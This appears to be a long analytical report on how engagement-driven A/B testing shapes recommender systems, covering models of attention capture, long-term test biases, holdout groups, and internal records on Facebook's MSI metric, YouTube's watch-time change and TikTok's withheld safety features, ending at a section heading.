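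Stated preference is the property closest to the definition of attention capture. In Cunningham's experience, answers to questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time correlate highly with engagement. Users also often express fairly positive attitudes toward content that the platform considers sensitive, and some rate misinformation as informative. If that holds generally, selecting on engagement lowers the accuracy of what people see while raising their approval of it. That would be a serious harm but not attention capture, which requires people to use a platform more than they say they want to. However, the surveys ask about single posts, and a person could approve of each of forty videos but still regret watching that many.

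### When behavior misreports what users want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan build a mathematical model of the gap between what users do and what they want. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may be right to infer that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. The researchers assume a platform that has no profit motive and aims only to make its users happy, and show that it can still go wrong if it infers their wishes from their behavior.

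Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful. It gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it still wants to continue with probability q. System 1 is impulsive. Each item appeals to it with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". When an item does appeal to it, the user moves on to the next one before system 2 can decide to leave.

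System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user is stuck until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of a visit is therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the user, judged by system 2, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

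Let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and suppose engineers launch a series of variants that raise p and change nothing else.

| Probability p that an item appeals to system 1 | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

Every step from 5 items to 14 would pass an A/B test on visit length, while the benefit falls from 10 to 1. At the next step the user abruptly quits. A different variant makes content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.89 with p still at zero. It also lengthens visits, from 5 items to 9, but the benefit rises from 10 to 18. A company that has only visit lengths cannot tell this variant from one that raises p to 0.8.

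In practice a change will often affect several of these quantities at once. Suppose items that appeal more to system 1 are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p. As p rises from zero, visit length and benefit both increase at first. The benefit peaks at 11.5, when visits average about 6 items. Visits then keep getting longer while the benefit falls, reaching zero when visits average nearly 20 items. In the launch formula, ρ is positive for the early launches and negative for the later ones. A company that checked its metric against users' satisfaction early on and found that they agreed would have no reason to suspect the later launches.

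Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the cases apart. A company can ask users how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they spend. It can insert a prompt to take a break, which people who are still interested will ignore and which will lead people who were stuck to leave. It can also track how many people come at all, since those with the best alternatives will stay away first as p rises.

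The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company, but not how often this happens. It also treats system 2's verdict as what the user really wants, which is a disputable judgment about people. On the other hand, the model may understate the harm, because it assumes that users know how easily they get stuck and never start a visit they expect to regret. If real users underestimate p, they will keep making visits that leave them worse off, and a metric based on daily users will not reveal this.

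### Did anyone design it?

So far the variants have been random, with effects on u that average zero, but real variants come from people with goals. In companies that Cunningham describes, individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has consulted platform designers and product managers, reports that companies in many cases tie employees' performance measures to engagement. Promotions and bonuses can depend on it too. The commentary gives no count of such companies, but an engineer whose bonus depends on comments has a clear incentive to find ways to get more of them.

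This adds a term to the formula. If the variants that a team proposes have an average effect μ on u, then

average change in u per launch = μ + ρ · h · i · σ_u

Here μ comes from what people proposed, and the rest comes from which proposals the company kept. Suppose the launched variants lower u by 0.35σ_u on average. If all 1,000 tested variants average zero change in u, selection caused the entire drop. If they average −0.30σ_u, most of the drop was already in the proposals, and calling the result undirected would be misleading. A company could make this comparison if it measured u in its tests and kept the results of the variants it rejected.

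A dark pattern is an interface that benefits a service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make. The shopping site JustFab, for example, showed a countdown to the end of an offer that remained valid after the clock ran out. Researchers have found deceptive timers like this on 140 shopping sites. Fake countdowns are deliberate, but A/B testing helped make such devices effective. Behavioral research had established that urgency and other people's choices sway buyers, but a shop could use a few lines of code and a randomized test to find out how many minutes on the clock would make customers hurry without panicking, which the research could not show.

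A/B testing can also produce a dark pattern that nobody intended. Suppose a team tests several sizes for the "Sponsored" label on advertisements, and the smallest gets the most clicks. The team may credit the extra clicks to a cleaner design. But some may come from people who did not realize they were clicking on an advertisement, and the click rate does not distinguish these clicks from the others. Google once changed its labels in a way that made advertisements harder to distinguish from ordinary search results, then withdrew the change after a public backlash. That correction was possible because anyone could see the label. A shift in the mix of recommended videos is much harder for the public to notice and object to, because it differs for every user.

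The main argument that the accumulated behavior was designed is that executives choose the criterion. They can also change it, and they set targets and bonuses based on it. If the criterion is time spent, then growth in time spent is what the company asked for, and "undirected" can apply only to other traits, such as how users feel about that time. The argument is stronger if the company keeps the criterion after learning that ρ is negative for a trait it cares about.

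Engineers are poor at predicting what will work. At companies where one idea in ten improves the metric it was aimed at, they are unlikely to be steering traits they were not aiming at. Bibaut and colleagues describe thousands of experiments a year at Netflix, run by independent teams that develop their own short-term metrics but share long-term goals. No team has the job of adding up the side effects. Leaders may even want something other than what the tests select. Cunningham writes that they would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention, a trade the teams' targets do not reward.

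"Undirected" therefore fits a trait that nobody measured, that no proposal aimed at and that the criterion affected only by correlation. It doesn't fit a countdown timer, or a notification schedule that a team wrote to bring people back more often. Many real changes will fall in between, partly because the two terms in the formula influence each other. Engineers study past winners and propose more of the same. If quarrelsome posts won last year's tests on comments, this year's proposals may contain more ways to surface quarrels, written by people who think of them only as changes that get comments. The side effect of selection then shows up in μ, and anyone comparing proposals with launches would attribute it to the engineers.

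## What short tests miss

In the launch formula, a variant's measured effect differs from its true effect only by chance. Testing on more users reduces that error, but not the error from stopping early. A two-week test measures a variant's early effect on the people using the product at the time, with a ranking model and a stock of posts that the old version shaped. The users, the model and the posts all keep changing after launch, so the final effect may be larger or smaller than the measured one, or in the opposite direction.

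### Users who take months to respond

A notification brings some people back to an app within minutes. If it also makes them a little less willing to look at the next one, that effect builds up slowly, so a short test will measure the extra visits but miss almost all of the decline.

Facebook's data scientists tested sending users only a few notifications, the most relevant ones, such as those a model predicted they would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. Visits fell, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more, so they kept the test running for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group. The team thought that fewer interruptions led people to open the app more often on their own. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the team's account, gives the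 order of events but no figures.

Such a reversal can be slow. Suppose a person opens the app ten times a week, four of them because of a notification. The new version cuts the prompted visits to one, and the other six then grow by 1% a week. After two weeks the person opens the app 29% less than before, and total visits don't pass the old level until the 41st week. The version with more notifications would look better in any shorter test, so a company that relied on such tests would keep adding notifications, reducing both satisfaction and eventual use.

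Instagram, which Meta also owns, has cut its notifications too. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had stopped choosing notifications by predicted click-through rate, the share that people tap. Instead, it chose those with the largest incremental impact, meaning the most additional activity compared with sending nothing. This substantially reduced the number sent, and engagement did not fall. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system, which penalizes repetitive notifications, lowered daily volume and raised the click-through rate. The second result is weaker evidence, since dropping notifications that people ignore raises the click-through rate even if nobody's behavior changes.

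Google found a similar delay in advertising. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied "ads blindness", a decline in people's inclination to click on the ads beside their search results, and its opposite, "sightedness". Both depend on the quality of the ads a person has already seen or clicked, including how relevant they were and how good the linked pages were. Suppose a search page shows 10% more ads and people at first click on each one as often as before, so clicks rise by 10%. If the extra ads are poor and people gradually become 12% less likely to click on any ad, clicks end up about 3% below where they started.

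An experimenter can isolate the lasting effect of seeing more ads by showing one group extra ads for some weeks and then showing both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned earlier. Google's researchers also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term metrics, so the company could make decisions without waiting months for each one. Google then gave ad quality more weight in the auction that selects ads and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) suggest in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that much of the method would also work for slow changes in how often people visit a site.

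In both cases the more intrusive version did better in a short test but worse in a longer one. However, both results come from companies that chose to publish them, and in both the users' interest turned out to match the company's. A company that found that heavy notifications permanently raised use would have less reason to publish the result. The two cases show that short tests can wrongly make attention-capturing versions look better, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

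### A user base in transition

The notification test was misleading because individuals changed their habits. A test can also be misleading when nobody's habits change, because a launch affects who leaves the service, and the makeup of the user base may take years to stabilize.

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, a theoretical paper from the review site Yelp, works this out with a simple model. A number of new users, say a million, join in every period. At the end of each period, every user leaves for good with probability

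(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations that the user gets and e is a loyalty that the platform cannot observe. Half of the new users belong to a well-served segment with q = 0.75, and the other half to a poorly served one with q = 0.25. In each segment, half have e = 0.75 and half have e = 0.25.

The user base reaches a *steady state* when as many people leave in each period as join. If 250,000 users of one type join each period and each leaves with probability c, that type settles at 250,000/c users. Loyal, well-served users leave with a probability of only 1/16, so they build up to 4 million. The service has 7.11 million users in total, and 5.33 million of them are in the well-served segment, even though equal numbers of users join the two segments.

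Suppose a team launches a variant that raises quality for the poorly served segment by 75%, from 0.25 to 0.4375, and lowers it for the well-served segment by 6.25%, from 0.75 to about 0.70. In the first period, 969,000 people leave instead of a million, and average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637, so the variant wins on both measures. If the company gives it to everyone, the model predicts the following user numbers.

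| Periods after the change | Users (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.11 | |
| 1 | 7.14 | +0.4% |
| 2 | 7.15 | +0.6% |
| 6 | 7.12 | +0.1% |
| 7 | 7.11 | −0.03% |
| 12 | 7.05 | −0.9% |
| 24 | 6.95 | −2.3% |
| Steady state | 6.86 | −3.5% |

Poorly served users leave quickly, so any improvement for them soon reduces departures. The loss among loyal, well-served users takes longer to appear because they rarely leave. Their chance of leaving in a period rises only from 6.3% to 7.4%, but there are so many of them that the extra departures eventually outweigh the early gain.

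On a service that bills monthly, a period would be about a month, and a six-month test would still show a gain. In another of Ma's examples, quality rises from 0.25 to 0.525 for one segment and falls from 0.75 to 0.69 for the other. The total takes 69 periods to drop below its starting level, or nearly six years if a period is a month.

Ma offers no field data, and the reversal happens only under fairly narrow conditions. The poorly served segment's percentage gain in quality must be more than nine times the well-served segment's percentage loss. The model also assumes that people who leave never come back. But a team trying to improve the experience of an underserved group, while making it slightly worse for everyone else, could plausibly meet the conditions without knowing it. The error does not favor attention capture in particular. In the model, a steady state with fewer users also has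 lower average quality, so both the company and its users are worse off.

### Ranking models that keep learning

A variant under test often has to work with a ranking model that learned from the old version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

bias = (effect measured while a small share of users has the variant) − (effect once everyone has it and the system has adjusted)

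Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, expect tests to understate the effect of a new version in most cases. If 5% of users have a new ranking model, most of the data it trains on comes from the old model's choices. A niche item that needs many users before it catches on will not get them from that 5%, and a multiplayer game may not have enough players online.

Zheng and Zhao report two cases. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before each of its two launch phases, but analyses after each launch found a gain. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and that the ranking model gave more exposure to items that did well in it. In the other case, changes to the ranking model's objective produced small gains in testing and consistently larger ones after launch. They give no effect sizes for either case and do not explain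 how they measured the gains after launch, so the cases illustrate the bias but not its size.

This bias pushes in the opposite direction from the winner's curse, and it also applies to side effects. If a variant's gain in comments grows after launch because the model gets better at finding posts that provoke them, any harm that comes with those comments is likely to grow too. This change falls under the last term of Price's equation.

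#### The sleep-reminder campaign

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed an experiment in which one of China's largest short-video services tried to reduce how much people used it. The service has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. The company asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

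From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the company added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one reminder. A user typically gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of them. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder.

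The treatment group used the app 14.75% more during those night hours than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference disappeared. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the ranking model learned from the campaign. The model had rarely shown some users videos related to celebrities before, so it had little evidence that those users would watch them. Users' responses to the reminders supplied this evidence, and the model changed what it recommended. Several results fit this explanation. The share of gaming videos in the treatment group's feeds rose by about 4% and the share of anime by more than 2%, while the shares of books and news fell. Categories that had often appeared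 alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained more. Viewing of live streams, which a separate part of the app handles, did not change.

The researchers could not observe the model directly, and some of the evidence fits the explanation less well. Celebrity videos themselves gained less than gaming videos, and the mix of videos had already shifted during the campaign week, although the platform updates its models in batches. Staying up later could also explain part of the shift. If people watch more gaming and anime videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, the mix of their viewing would change even if the ranking model had learned nothing. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change. Among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus, night use rose by an estimated 93%.

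A one-week test would have detected the rise in use but not that it lasted. A team whose launch criterion was less late-night use would have dropped the reminders, but a team whose criterion was more time spent would have launched them, since 2.18% is a bigger gain than any of the eight that the DASHEN team reported for their feeds.

The campaign is strong evidence that a product can change in a direction nobody intended, because the company said it wanted the opposite. It is much weaker evidence of attention capture. Luo and colleagues had no survey data and acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare remains an open question. The extra viewing may have come from people who found videos they liked better, or from people who later regretted staying up to watch.

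### Creators who respond to attention

Recommender systems also influence the people who make the content, since creators can see how many likes and comments their posts get. A test that splits viewers into two groups is badly suited to measuring how creators react. Suppose a new ranking model doubles the likes that quarrelsome posts get among the 5% of viewers who have it. The creators of those posts will see only 5% more likes, which is hard to notice, but after a full launch they will see twice as many. Even if some creators respond during the test by writing more of these posts, viewers in both groups will see them, so the effect will cancel out when the company compares the groups.

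*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment that randomized producers to measure their response. It ran on Twitter in September 2021 and covered 4.9 million users who posted at least once during the test. For two weeks, the system multiplied the relevance scores of posts by one third of these users by 16, which moved the posts up in other people's feeds. The boosted users did not know about the boost and could see only the responses they received.

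On average, boosted users received 724 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six more minutes on Twitter than the control group, or roughly 1% more. They also posted more and liked more of other people's posts. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that each additional response led to about 8 more seconds of use on average, and every 24 responses led to about one more post. Among the most responsive 1% of users, each response led to an average of more than two extra minutes of use. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but used Twitter less regularly than others.

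This kind of test is also limited, because the 1% figure applies only when a small group gets the boost. If Twitter had multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of posts would have stayed the same and no one would have gained attention. For this reason, the researchers estimated the effect of each response separately.

They suggest that a platform could use these estimates in its ranking:

score = s × (1 + λθ)

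Here s is the probability that the reader will respond to the post, θ is how much a response would increase the author's activity, and λ is how much weight the platform gives to that increase. The system would then sometimes show a reader a post because a like is likely to make its author spend more time on the platform. A company that adopted this rule would be deliberately pursuing authors' time, so it would be hard to call the result undirected.

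The experiment measured how much people posted, but not whether they changed what they posted about. It supports the claim that attention affects creators' behavior, but the claim that creators adapt their content to a new ranking model needs other evidence. Zheng and Zhao explain the thumbnail results by this kind of adaptation, though they did not test that explanation.

### What a holdout group corrects

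A company can address some of these problems by keeping a holdout group. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a group of users out of all of them to measure the tests' cumulative long-term effect. Some legal proposals would require large platforms to keep holdout groups.

A holdout that lasts a year gives slow habits time to form. It also compares the current product directly with the old one, which avoids adding up separately measured gains that the winner's curse inflates. In Ma's example, with monthly periods, a year-long holdout would correctly show a loss, provided that the company also assigns a share of new users to it. The measured loss would be 0.9%, only about a quarter of the eventual loss.

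Its precision depends almost entirely on the size of the holdout group, because the other group is so much larger. To reach the usual 80% power, the holdout needs

n = 8σ²/δ²

users, half as many as each group needs in an evenly split test. Suppose half of a service's users open it on any given day, and the company wants to detect a relative fall of 0.2%, from 50% to 49.9%. The holdout then needs 2 million people. If it contains 1% of users, the service must have 200 million. A smaller platform would have to hold back a larger share or accept that it can detect only larger effects.

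A year-long holdout requires the company to keep old software running, and the people in the group miss a year of improvements, including any safety features. A single holdout measures the total effect of all the launches but can't identify which one caused a problem. To learn that for sixty launches a year, a company could hold back each one from a different 1% of users, but then 60% of its users would each miss one change. If the groups overlapped instead, engineers would have to keep the old and new versions of sixty changes working in many combinations.

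A longer holdout does not remove the errors that arise because both groups share a system. The holdout group sees posts by the same creators as everyone else, so if creators become more quarrelsome in response to a launch, both groups will see more quarrels and the comparison will understate the change. A ranking model trained on everyone's behavior causes the same problem. Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds for this reason. Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own group, but say this can be too expensive at scale. It would also not correct for changes in what creators post. A platform could keep whole countries on the old version, but it would have only a few units to compare, and posts cross borders.

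A holdout also doesn't change what the company is trying to find out. After a year, Facebook judged the notification test partly by how much people used the product. If the people who got more notifications had still been using it more, a company that looked only at use would have kept sending the extra notifications, whether or not anyone liked them. To detect attention capture, it would also have to ask both groups whether their time was well spent. That would take little effort compared with running the holdout. In the earlier example of 100 launches, the company needed only about 13,000 answers from each group, which it could get from a holdout of a million people if 1.3% responded. But the survey would miss people who had already quit, so a product that drove away its least satisfied users would look better than it was.

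## What company records show at Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

Outsiders rarely see the research notes, launch reviews and chat messages in which company staff discuss their experiments. Most of the public record on Facebook comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee whose lawyers gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. Most of the record on TikTok comes from lawsuits by US states, whose lawyers obtained company documents and quoted the parts that helped their case. YouTube's own executives are the main source on its biggest metric change.

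A company document quoted in a lawsuit is evidence that an employee wrote those words, but a state's account of what the company meant by them is an allegation. TikTok disputes much of what the states allege.

### Facebook's point system

Facebook lets people respond to a post with a like or with an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry". The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking system counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Post's investigation adds that Facebook took a reaction as a sign of a stronger impression than a like because it requires an extra step. One employee asked colleagues whether the extra weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

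Facebook soon made the weight part of a larger system. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, that the company studied the problem and never really learned the cause. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company said less publicly about its other motive, reversing the decline in comments and original posts.

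Facebook's new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points to each interaction. Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that lists the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

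A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different values for event replies.)

If interactions between friends keep their full value, a six-word insult from a friend adds 30 points to a post, as much as likes from 30 friends. Four strangers who each leave a comment in a quarrel add 36 points, even after the discount for strangers. The rule for a significant comment checked its length but not whether it was kind.

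Facebook employees had a little over a month to choose the weights for each type of interaction. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed a low value on having their posts reshared. The final scale still gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words added.

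The team also used experiments in which Facebook had given some posts slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected partly what people said they valued and partly what got them to post more. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey could show that people valued comments from friends, but not whether they wanted to see posts that started arguments.

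### More daily users, lower ratings

Facebook tested three strengths of the formula on some of its users before launch. In published accounts, MSI helped the company on most measures, but the accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, write that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz, citing a research note from November 2019, writes that MSI raised daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds throughout 2018. Both could be true if people spent more time on the feed and less on other parts of the service, but neither account shows whether this happened.

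In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had declined in quality. More people were coming back each day while rating the product lower, which fits the definition of attention capture. Neither account reports the size of the decline or whether the surveys compared randomly assigned groups. According to one memo, people also considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, so part of the change had worked as Zuckerberg had promised.

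In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains.

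In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

The parties' reports provide some evidence about what people posted about, which the Twitter experiment did not examine. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, because parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices, and politics was changing at the same time. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with clashes over Catalan separatism.

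### What Facebook fixed, and how quickly

In April 2018, three months after launching its Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking metric, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. It took much longer to act on its findings about anger and misinformation.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Researchers had found the same about reshares. That April a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the ranking formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people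 further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then gave Zuckerberg a proposal to extend the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

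That sentence is the closest thing in Facebook's public record to a written launch criterion, although it is Stepanov's account of a meeting. It made MSI a guardrail metric, so a large enough fall in MSI would block the team's attempt to correct the side effects of optimizing for MSI. If the launch criterion is the same quantity as the ranking model's reward, live experiments can't show whether that reward is a good one. Facebook also had other measures, including daily users and its surveys, but the condition in Stepanov's memo was about MSI.

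Facebook could also cut a post's score in half if its models judged the post to be bad. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

Facebook first cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would go to zero around October 1. According to the July proposal, the team had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. Nieman Lab reports that after the change users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their level of activity did not change.

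That evidence suggests Facebook could have reduced the harm without losing engagement, but the last step removed only 1.5 points in a formula that gave 30 for a comment, so it is not surprising that activity did not move. The test's ability to detect a small change also depends on how many users it had, which is not in the summary. The result does not show that removing the full five points in 2017 would have left engagement unchanged, and it is of little use for predicting the effect of larger changes, such as removing downstream MSI for every topic. Zuckerberg thought that change might reduce engagement. In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share posts, but only for political content.

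Facebook's spokespeople told reporters that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. They also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization, which is why the company has an integrity team.

#### What was designed

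Facebook's employees chose the weights deliberately and wrote down their reasons. They also meant to get people to comment and post more. The published documents contain no plan to make the feed angrier or Polish parties more negative, and several employees were dismayed to learn of these effects. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together but that the platform was too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire.

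This supports calling the effects undirected in 2018, although the employee who asked about controversial posts had already foreseen part of them. The description fits less well after the research of 2018 and 2019. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had received a proposed fix and put a condition on it. Nobody had designed the amplification of divisive posts, but by then Facebook was choosing to keep it for most topics.

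### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube changed its main metric in 2012, six years before Facebook introduced MSI. Its recommendations had favored videos that people were likely to click on, which rewards misleading titles and thumbnails. After the change, they favored videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 post on the company's blog that views immediately fell by 20%. If the launch criterion had still been views, YouTube would have dropped the change.

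Later that year the company set itself a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level at the time. It reached the goal in October 2016. In John Doerr's book on corporate goal-setting, *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow recalls that YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, although this conflicted with the goal. Watch time was down half a percent after a few weeks, but within months it had recovered and was rising. YouTube chose to publicize this case, as Facebook did with its year-long notification test.

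Watch time is a better measure than clicks of whether a video met viewers' expectations, because disappointed viewers leave. But as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, watch time doesn't show whether someone is still interested or is finding it hard to stop. YouTube has since added survey-based measures of satisfaction.

YouTube had a public target for hours watched, so the growth in viewing was intended. Its executives have nevertheless testified that they did not design the product to maximize time. Both can be true only if the company was willing to give up viewing time for other things, as it did for a few weeks with the tabloid videos. Its launch records would show how often it did so, but they are not public. In 2026 a jury found YouTube and Meta negligent in the case of a woman who blamed them for her social media addiction, as reported in Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over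 experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026), but a verdict about one person's harm does not show how often YouTube gave up viewing time.

### A protection that TikTok withheld

In late 2021 TikTok developed a protective change to its recommender system that would interrupt long runs of videos about subjects such as depression, loneliness and self-harm. It began giving the change to users in early 2022 but kept about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version, in effect as a holdout group. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the test, which TikTok called a "backtest", ran for up to a year.

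Two documents describe the test: a 14-page internal review from March 2023, which Bloomberg obtained although a court had sealed it, and New York's amended complaint against TikTok, which the state filed on August 31, 2026, and a judge unsealed on October 7. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) cites the review's description of this choice as a "delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to tell how the protection affected the number of people who opened the app each day.

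A 16-year-old in New York State died by suicide less than four weeks after TikTok assigned his account to the holdout group. The review found that, "by design", the protection had not taken effect on his account, and that nearly 10% of the videos he saw in his last two weeks broke TikTok's rules. Biometric Update notes in *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* that these findings do not by themselves establish that TikTok caused his death.

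A company can have a legitimate reason to withhold a safety feature from some users, because it needs a comparison group to learn whether the feature works in the long run. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), the two US senators who wrote to TikTok about the experiment, acknowledge that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They object that TikTok seemed more interested in the effect on engagement, and that the comparison group apparently included minors.

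By the earlier holdout calculation, 2 million people, or about 1.3% of TikTok's US users at the time, are enough to detect a 0.2% fall in daily users. TikTok's holdout was more than seven times as large, enough to detect a fall of about 0.07%. TikTok's own reviewers recommended substantially cutting the share of users excluded from the protection and setting a shorter limit on how long an account could stay in such a test.

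The record shows that TikTok measured the protection's effect on its daily users and accepted a risk to some users to do so. It does not show that the effect on daily users determined whether the protection launched, because 90% of US users already had it. The senators asked for the test results and every metric TikTok had used. They also asked whether the company had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on growth.

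### Placebo versions of a safety control

New York's complaint also describes three experiments with Algo Refresh, a feature TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let people reset their recommendations. According to the state, TikTok gave some users who pressed the reset button a version that looked normal but did not reset anything. It placed more than 19,000 users in such a group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May, about 63,000 in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. New York alleges that TikTok compared these users with those who had the working version to see how the reset affected time spent and advertising revenue.

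People who ask for a reset differ from people who don't, so a fair comparison has to be among people who asked. A placebo button makes that comparison possible. If only 2% of users pressed the button, a test comparing everyone who has it with everyone who lacks it would need about 50 times as many users as a test with a placebo, because 98% of each group would behave the same whatever the button did.

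The test disadvantages people who asked for a reset, believed they had received one and may have needed it. A product manager for digital well-being at TikTok objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and wrote, "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." Another employee defended the method as a common approach to product testing. TikTok could have avoided the deception by telling a random group that the reset would take effect a few days later, although people who knew about the delay might have behaved differently.

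New York also alleges that the working version reset recommendations for only 200 videos before TikTok went back to using the person's earlier history. At 400 videos a day, the typical figure in the sleep-reminder experiment, the reset would last half a day.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and disputes the state's description of Algo Refresh. It told Reuters that it routinely tests new products and features to see how they work in real conditions. As reported, neither New York's allegations nor TikTok's reply includes a survey of whether people who had a working reset liked their recommendations better afterward. If TikTok measured only time and revenue, it could not tell whether the feature did what users wanted.

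### A time limit that was not supposed to reduce time

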